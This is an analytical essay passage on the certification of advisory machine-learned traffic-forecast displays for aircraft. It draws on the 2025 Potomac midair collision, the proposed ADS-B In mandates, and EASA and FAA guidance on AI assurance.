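The redrawn circuit display shows forecasts and gives warnings, but the pilot decides what to do about them. A developer could use this to argue that the aid needs less proof than an autopilot:

1. The aid only informs the pilot.
2. The pilot checks the information before acting on it.
3. A wrong output therefore has minor effects.
4. Modest assurance is therefore enough.

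### The cost of keeping an aid out

The argument is strongest when the alternative to a lightly assured aid is no aid at all. Suppose full assurance makes an aid so expensive that only 5% of light aircraft carry it, while a lightly assured version reaches 50%. Both prevent 30% of the collisions their aircraft would otherwise have had. The expensive version also causes new collisions equal to 0.3% of that number, and the cheap one causes ten times as many. For every 100 collisions expected in the whole fleet, the expensive version prevents a net

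5 × (0.30 − 0.003) = 1.5

and the cheap version prevents

50 × (0.30 − 0.03) = 13.5

With these invented figures, the cheap aid has a large advantage, which it would lose only if it caused about 27 collisions for every 30 it prevented.

Keeping useful equipment out of the cockpit can also put people at risk. In November 2024 the FAA told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, that it would not pursue further ADS-B requirements for operators. Two months later an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to implement earlier recommendations on ADS-B In among the contributing factors. The displays the board wanted show measured positions, so the accident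 supports traffic information in general more than learned forecasts.

The calculation must also include the collisions that an aid causes. Light assurance makes their number harder to estimate, because the developer has searched less thoroughly for the errors that cause them. Some of the people at risk are in the other aircraft, and they neither chose the aid nor benefit from its low price.

### The collision over the Potomac

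On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional airliner was approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport from the south. Its crew agreed to circle to runway 33 instead of landing straight ahead on runway 1, which took the aircraft across a helicopter route along the river. An Army helicopter was flying down that route on a check flight with night-vision goggles. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, by NTSB chair Homendy (2026), sets out the investigators' findings. The table combines the events with alerts that the investigators simulated afterwards.

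| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| About 120 | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the airliner; the instructor pilot reports it in sight |
| 59 | Simulated: an ADS-B system tells the airliner's crew "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" |
| 48 | Simulated: the tablets in the helicopter give an alert |
| 35 | Simulated: the ADS-B system gives the airliner's crew a second alert |
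| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the airliner in sight |
| 19 | TCAS II gives the airliner's crew a traffic advisory |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind, but a press of a microphone button in the helicopter blocks the words |
| 6 | The instructor tells the pilot flying the helicopter to come left |
| 1 | The airliner's crew sees the helicopter |

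When the instructor reported the airliner in sight, the lights of up to five airliners were tightly clustered near the horizon. The investigators concluded that he had probably identified the wrong airliner.

The simulated alerts to the airliner would have required the helicopter's position, which the helicopter was not broadcasting that night. A receiver would have had to get the position from another source, such as radar data relayed by ground stations.

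TCAS II gave no resolution advisories because it suppresses them below 900 feet during a descent. In further simulations, ACAS Xa gave its traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier than TCAS II, but its current limits would also have suppressed the resolution advisory. When the investigators changed the logic to allow resolution advisories down to 300 feet, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%.

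### Information that changes a flight path

The first premise is true only in the sense that an advisory aid doesn't move the controls. But information can change a flight path almost as directly as an instruction can.

When the controller asked about the airliner a second time, the helicopter crew heard a question but no instruction. The instructor apparently took this to mean they were too close to the aircraft landing on runway 1, to his right. He told the pilot to come left, adding "I think that's why he's asking", and the helicopter began to move left, the direction the airliner was coming from. An aid that shows an intruder's future position incorrectly could prompt the same kind of turn without telling the pilot to make it.

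Information can also stop a pilot from acting. The airliner's crew could hear the controller's side of the conversation, including his approval for the helicopter to keep its distance visually. The investigators could not establish whether the crew took this in, but thought it might have reassured the pilots that they could concentrate on landing. In the circuit, a dashed path that curves away from the ownship is similarly reassuring, and it gives a pilot who believes it a reason to spend the next few seconds on something else.

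### How late pilots see each other

The second premise depends mostly on eyesight, and pilots see other aircraft late. According to research that Homendy cites, pilots of fixed-wing aircraft spend only 30 to 35% of their time scanning outside, and less when a task needs their attention in the cockpit. In test flights, pilots without an alert mostly saw the other aircraft only once it was within 1 to 2 nautical miles. In a model based on those flights, when two aircraft close at 120 knots in daylight, the chance that a pilot has seen the intruder does not reach 85% until 12 seconds before the collision.

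In the circuit the aircraft close at 200 knots. Suppose that the chance of spotting an aircraft in any one second is proportional to its apparent area, which grows with the inverse square of the distance. The probability of having seen it by t seconds before the collision, at closing speed v, is then

P = 1 − e^(−K / v²t)

where K depends on the size of the aircraft and how well the pilot searches. If K matches the 85% figure, a pilot in the circuit has a 34% chance of having seen the intruder 20 seconds before the collision. The chance reaches 85% only 4.3 seconds before, and TCAS II allows a pilot five seconds just to begin responding. This is a rough estimate, but it shows how quickly the time for a visual check shrinks as closing speed rises.

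An alert that gives a direction helps by narrowing the pilot's search to a small part of the windscreen. Homendy cites findings that spoken alerts significantly improve detection and reaction times. This favours advisory aids, but the airliner's crew might not have been able to confirm even a correct alert. The TCAS II advisory consisted only of the words "Traffic, traffic", so the first officer would have had to look at a display, find the symbol for the traffic a mile ahead and look outside. For the next nine seconds the helicopter was probably indistinguishable from the city lights behind it.

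A pilot who looks and sees nothing therefore learns less than it may seem. In the earlier example with rare conflicts, 9% of alerts were correct. If pilots manage to find the intruder in half of those cases, the probability that the alert is correct after an unsuccessful look is

0.09 × 0.5 / (0.09 × 0.5 + 0.91) = 4.7%

The unsuccessful look has roughly halved the probability of a conflict, which is not enough to dismiss the alert.

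Controllers have a similar problem with the conflict alerts on their radar screens. Homendy cites an analysis of 607 of these alerts by Allendoerfer and colleagues (2007). Controllers did not respond to 44% of the alerts at terminal facilities, and no operational errors followed in those cases. An estimated 81 to 87% of alerts were nuisances. On the night of the collision, the controller responded about six seconds after the alert began, partly because he was finishing an exchange with another helicopter.

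Eyesight is also no better than other sensors at checking a forecast. The pilot can look out and see the visiting aircraft in the circuit exactly where the display shows it, even if its predicted path is wrong, and seeing the correct position may make the pilot trust that path more.

The pilot and the model may also fail for the same reason (a common-cause failure), because both have learned what usually happens. In the year before the accident, only 5 to 7% of arrivals from the south landed on runway 33. The instructor probably expected the airliner to land on runway 1, as nearly all such arrivals did. A predictor trained on the same arrivals would probably have predicted runway 1 too, until the airliner began to circle. Local pilots are best able to judge a forecast in the circuit, but they also expect aircraft to turn at the usual place.

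The second premise therefore holds best when the aid reports where an aircraft is now, in good light and with time to spare. It is weakest when the aid forecasts an unusual manoeuvre at short range. It doesn't hold at all when the aid wrongly shows no conflict, because the pilot has no alert to check.

### The proposals to require ADS-B In

The collision prompted Congress to take up a long-standing recommendation as legislation, but it had not finished work on the bill by late November 2026. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require aircraft that must transmit ADS-B to receive it as well. In February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 in favour, as AVweb's *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act* reports, but the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds required under the fast-track procedure.

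The House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act. In AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act*, Homendy said it was "flat-out wrong" to claim that an early version fully met the board's recommendations. According to AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act*, the NTSB accepted the bill after later changes. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) still wanted more for commercial aircraft.

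On 17 November 2026 the leaders of the two transport committees announced an agreement in principle. Walsh (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that the agreement would require aircraft with ADS-B Out to carry ADS-B In, but that the rules for military aircraft remain unresolved. Both chambers still have to pass a final text. The FAA has stopped controllers from relying solely on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, according to KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*.

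The Senate bill sets a deadline of 31 December 2031. It allows cheaper options, including portable receivers, for private aircraft under 12,500 pounds (UA.News, *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment*, 2026). The requirement would apply only where ADS-B Out is already compulsory, so it would not guarantee that both aircraft in the circuit appear on each other's screens. But it would probably put receivers into many more light aircraft, and a learned predictor could use the data they receive.

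### When small faults add up

The third premise is about severity. The FAA grades misleading traffic information in small aeroplanes from minor to major, so an advisory role can support a minor grade but does not guarantee one.

The proof required depends largely on how the developer words the intended function. But a pilot can choose to use the same dashed circles to look for traffic or to decide when to turn. If pilots in trials turn or slow down because of the forecast, the developer should grade it for that use, even if the manual describes a different one.

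A wrong forecast may coincide with a real conflict more often than a developer expects, because an unusual manoeuvre can cause both. Suppose 1% of encounters include a badly wrong forecast and 1 in 1,000 is a conflict. If the two were independent, they would coincide once in 100,000 encounters. But if unusual manoeuvres make the predictor badly wrong in half of the real conflicts, the two would coincide once in 2,000 encounters, or 50 times as often.

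The Potomac collision also shows why applicants have to consider failure conditions together, since several of the faults and limits involved would have seemed tolerable on their own.

| Fault or limit | Why it seemed tolerable | What it took away |
|---|---|---|
| Interference removed the word "circling" from the controller's message | The rest of the message got through | A clue that the airliner would cross the helicopter's route |
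| A microphone press lasted 0.8 seconds | It blocked part of one sentence | The instruction to pass behind |
| The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet low | The errors were within permitted tolerances | More than the 75 feet of height between the route and the approach path near the shore |
| TCAS II announced only "Traffic, traffic" | It worked as designed | The direction in which to look |
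| The helicopter crew could not hear the tablets | The tablets were additional equipment | Up to 48 seconds of warning |

None of these faults came from a learned predictor, and the NTSB attributes the accident mainly to the placement of the route, poor oversight and too much reliance on visual separation. But an error in an advisory aid would add another fault to such a list. The error matters little if another layer of protection works, but the other layers may be failing at the same time.

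### What regulators ask of a function that only assists

Regulators have not settled the rules for machine-learned functions, but they don't exempt those that only assist. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, classifies AI by how much authority it has. Level 1 covers AI that assists a person, and Level 2 covers what EASA calls human-AI teaming, which includes systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight. The circuit display would belong in Level 1.

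EASA's guidance covers both levels, and so does its first proposal for rules, NPA 2025-07 of November 2025. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) names AI assurance, human factors and ethics as the proposal's key subjects. Bailey's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", which is some encouragement for makers of advisory aids.

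UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* lists the four parts of the underlying framework. The second column describes how each part applies to the traffic aid.

| Part of the framework | What it would involve for the traffic aid |
|---|---|
| Trustworthiness analysis | Defining what the predictor is for, where it may operate and what happens when it is wrong |
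| Learning assurance | Showing that the recorded flights suit that purpose and that training and testing were sound |
| Explainability | Giving the pilot and the investigator enough information to understand an output |
| Safety risk mitigation | Limiting the risk that remains because nobody can fully inspect the model |

A runtime monitor fits best in the last of the four parts, mitigation. *CoDANN II*, a joint study by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, examines runtime monitoring for visual traffic detection and ways to recognise images unlike the training data. Because mitigation is only one of the four parts, a developer should expect a monitor to supplement the evidence about data and training, not replace it. Brat and Pai similarly argue that designers must still assure the function inside a runtime assurance architecture.

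The UK document also says that the current European specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover these systems. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) makes the same point about software standards. This gap makes it hard to give an advisory aid lighter treatment, because regulators must first agree on what full treatment is.

In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA says that the assurance effort should match the safety risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". EASA thus accepts the premise of the advisory argument, that less dangerous functions need less proof. But reliance depends on what pilots do, so an advisory aid that they trust completely would need more evidence than one that they treat as a hint.

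Similarly, DO-178C doesn't require developers to qualify a tool if they verify its output by other means. Under the second premise, the pilot would verify the traffic forecast. But the pilot has a few seconds, shares the model's expectations and cannot see the future path, and an auditor would not accept verification under those conditions in any other part of the process.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, does not accept a lower level of control or understanding just because a system is called "AI".

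Much of the detail is still to come:

| Document | Date | State |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance for Levels 1 and 2, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Published, and the basis for the rules |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Generic framework, issued for comment |
| EASA guidance, Issue 03 | 2026 | Draft; comments were due by 12 August |
| Second EASA proposal | Planned for 2026 | Apparently not yet published |
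| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | 2024 | A plan, not a set of requirements |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Still a draft in 2025 | Joint process standard for machine learning in aviation |

The second EASA proposal matters most for a cockpit aid because it is due to adapt the generic framework to each branch of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms of the work, includes the rules for initial airworthiness, air operations and air traffic management. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* show this phase continuing into 2027.

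The FAA's roadmap distinguishes learned systems, whose parameters stay fixed in service, from learning systems, which continue to change. The FAA favours starting with lower-risk uses and building on that experience, which would suit an advisory aid. The roadmap does not specify how much evidence a monitor can replace, so a developer has to negotiate that with the FAA for each project. The joint standard from SAE and EUROCAE should eventually give both regulators a common process. Until they accept one, ASTM F3269-21 provides an architecture for the monitor but no method for showing that the learned part is good enough.

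### PilotEye

Daedalean's PilotEye shows that an advisory system can still have a lot to do. It uses a camera on the aircraft and neural networks to find other traffic, including gliders that transmit nothing, and alerts the pilot. It also detects birds and parachutes. *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), describes the system, which Daedalean developed with the US avionics maker Avidyne, as a backup to existing traffic systems.

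This intended function suits the advisory argument well. PilotEye reports current traffic, so a pilot can often check an alert by looking in the same direction. It also uses light instead of radio, so it does not share most of the faults of an ADS-B receiver. If it misses a glider, a pilot who has kept looking out is no worse off than without it. But dirt, fog and rain affect both the camera and the pilot's eyes, so Daedalean is working on sensors such as infrared cameras.

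Daedalean freezes the networks before installation and tests each update before technicians install it on the ground. Because conventional tracing does not work for the networks, the FAA and EASA are developing an approval method as the project proceeds, and each is following the other's progress.

The company had expected approval in early 2025. By the time of the AOPA article, PilotEye had passed two of four audits, and the third was due to begin that summer. In the FAA's usual sequence, the first two audits cover planning and development, and the third covers verification. The hardest part was therefore still ahead, because verification requires the developer to show that a network with no conventional specification does what it should. AOPA wrote that regulators had not yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. PilotEye does not appear to have been approved since.

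In August 2025 the Dutch drone manufacturer Destinus announced that it would acquire Daedalean and use its technology in civil and military unmanned aircraft. A network that now only alerts a pilot could then run on an aircraft with no pilot on board. The advisory argument applies to one installation of a network rather than to the network itself, because evidence that relied on a pilot looking out of the window would not apply to the drone.

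### The same forecast on a tablet

A developer can avoid most of this work by not installing the aid in the aircraft. A tablet strapped to a pilot's leg is not part of the approved aircraft, and a ground service such as AirCue sends its forecasts over a data link. Normally, nobody has to classify the severity of failures in either. The curved path that would need years of audits to appear on an instrument panel could therefore appear on a tablet after an ordinary software update.

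Lighter proof for tablets would make sense if pilots relied on them less. No published experiment appears to have tested this for traffic forecasts, and the evidence from the Potomac is mixed. The helicopter crew had tablets that could show ADS-B traffic, but other pilots from the unit told investigators that workload, not doubt about the data, usually kept them from watching the tablets during low flights along the river. They also could not have heard an alert, because their helmets were not connected to the tablets and the cabin was too loud.

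In a light aircraft, a pilot may well look at a tablet more often than at the panel. One reader commented under AVweb's report on the ROTOR Act, "I wouldn't dream of flying my Cessna 150" without ADS-B and an iPad. A single comment proves little, but many light aircraft have no other traffic display, so their pilots have nothing in the cockpit to compare the tablet with. A dashed circle on the screen also looks the same whether or not anyone has audited and approved the program that drew it.

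ALPA wants ADS-B In built into the flight deck, with visual and audible alerts, and opposes relying on portable devices. The helicopter crew's experience supports this position for airliners and military aircraft. For private pilots, cost matters more, and a portable receiver with plain ADS-B positions is probably much better than nothing. It provides measured positions with their quality codes, and the pilot can often confirm the positions by eye.

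A learned forecast on the same device is different because a pilot can rely on it just as much but has less ability to check it. If Congress passes the agreed requirement with the Senate's provision for portable receivers, the FAA will have to decide which receivers qualify. It could set few conditions for those that show measured positions and straight-line warnings, but require that the forecast from any learned predictor they also run never remove an aircraft from the screen or cancel a warning.
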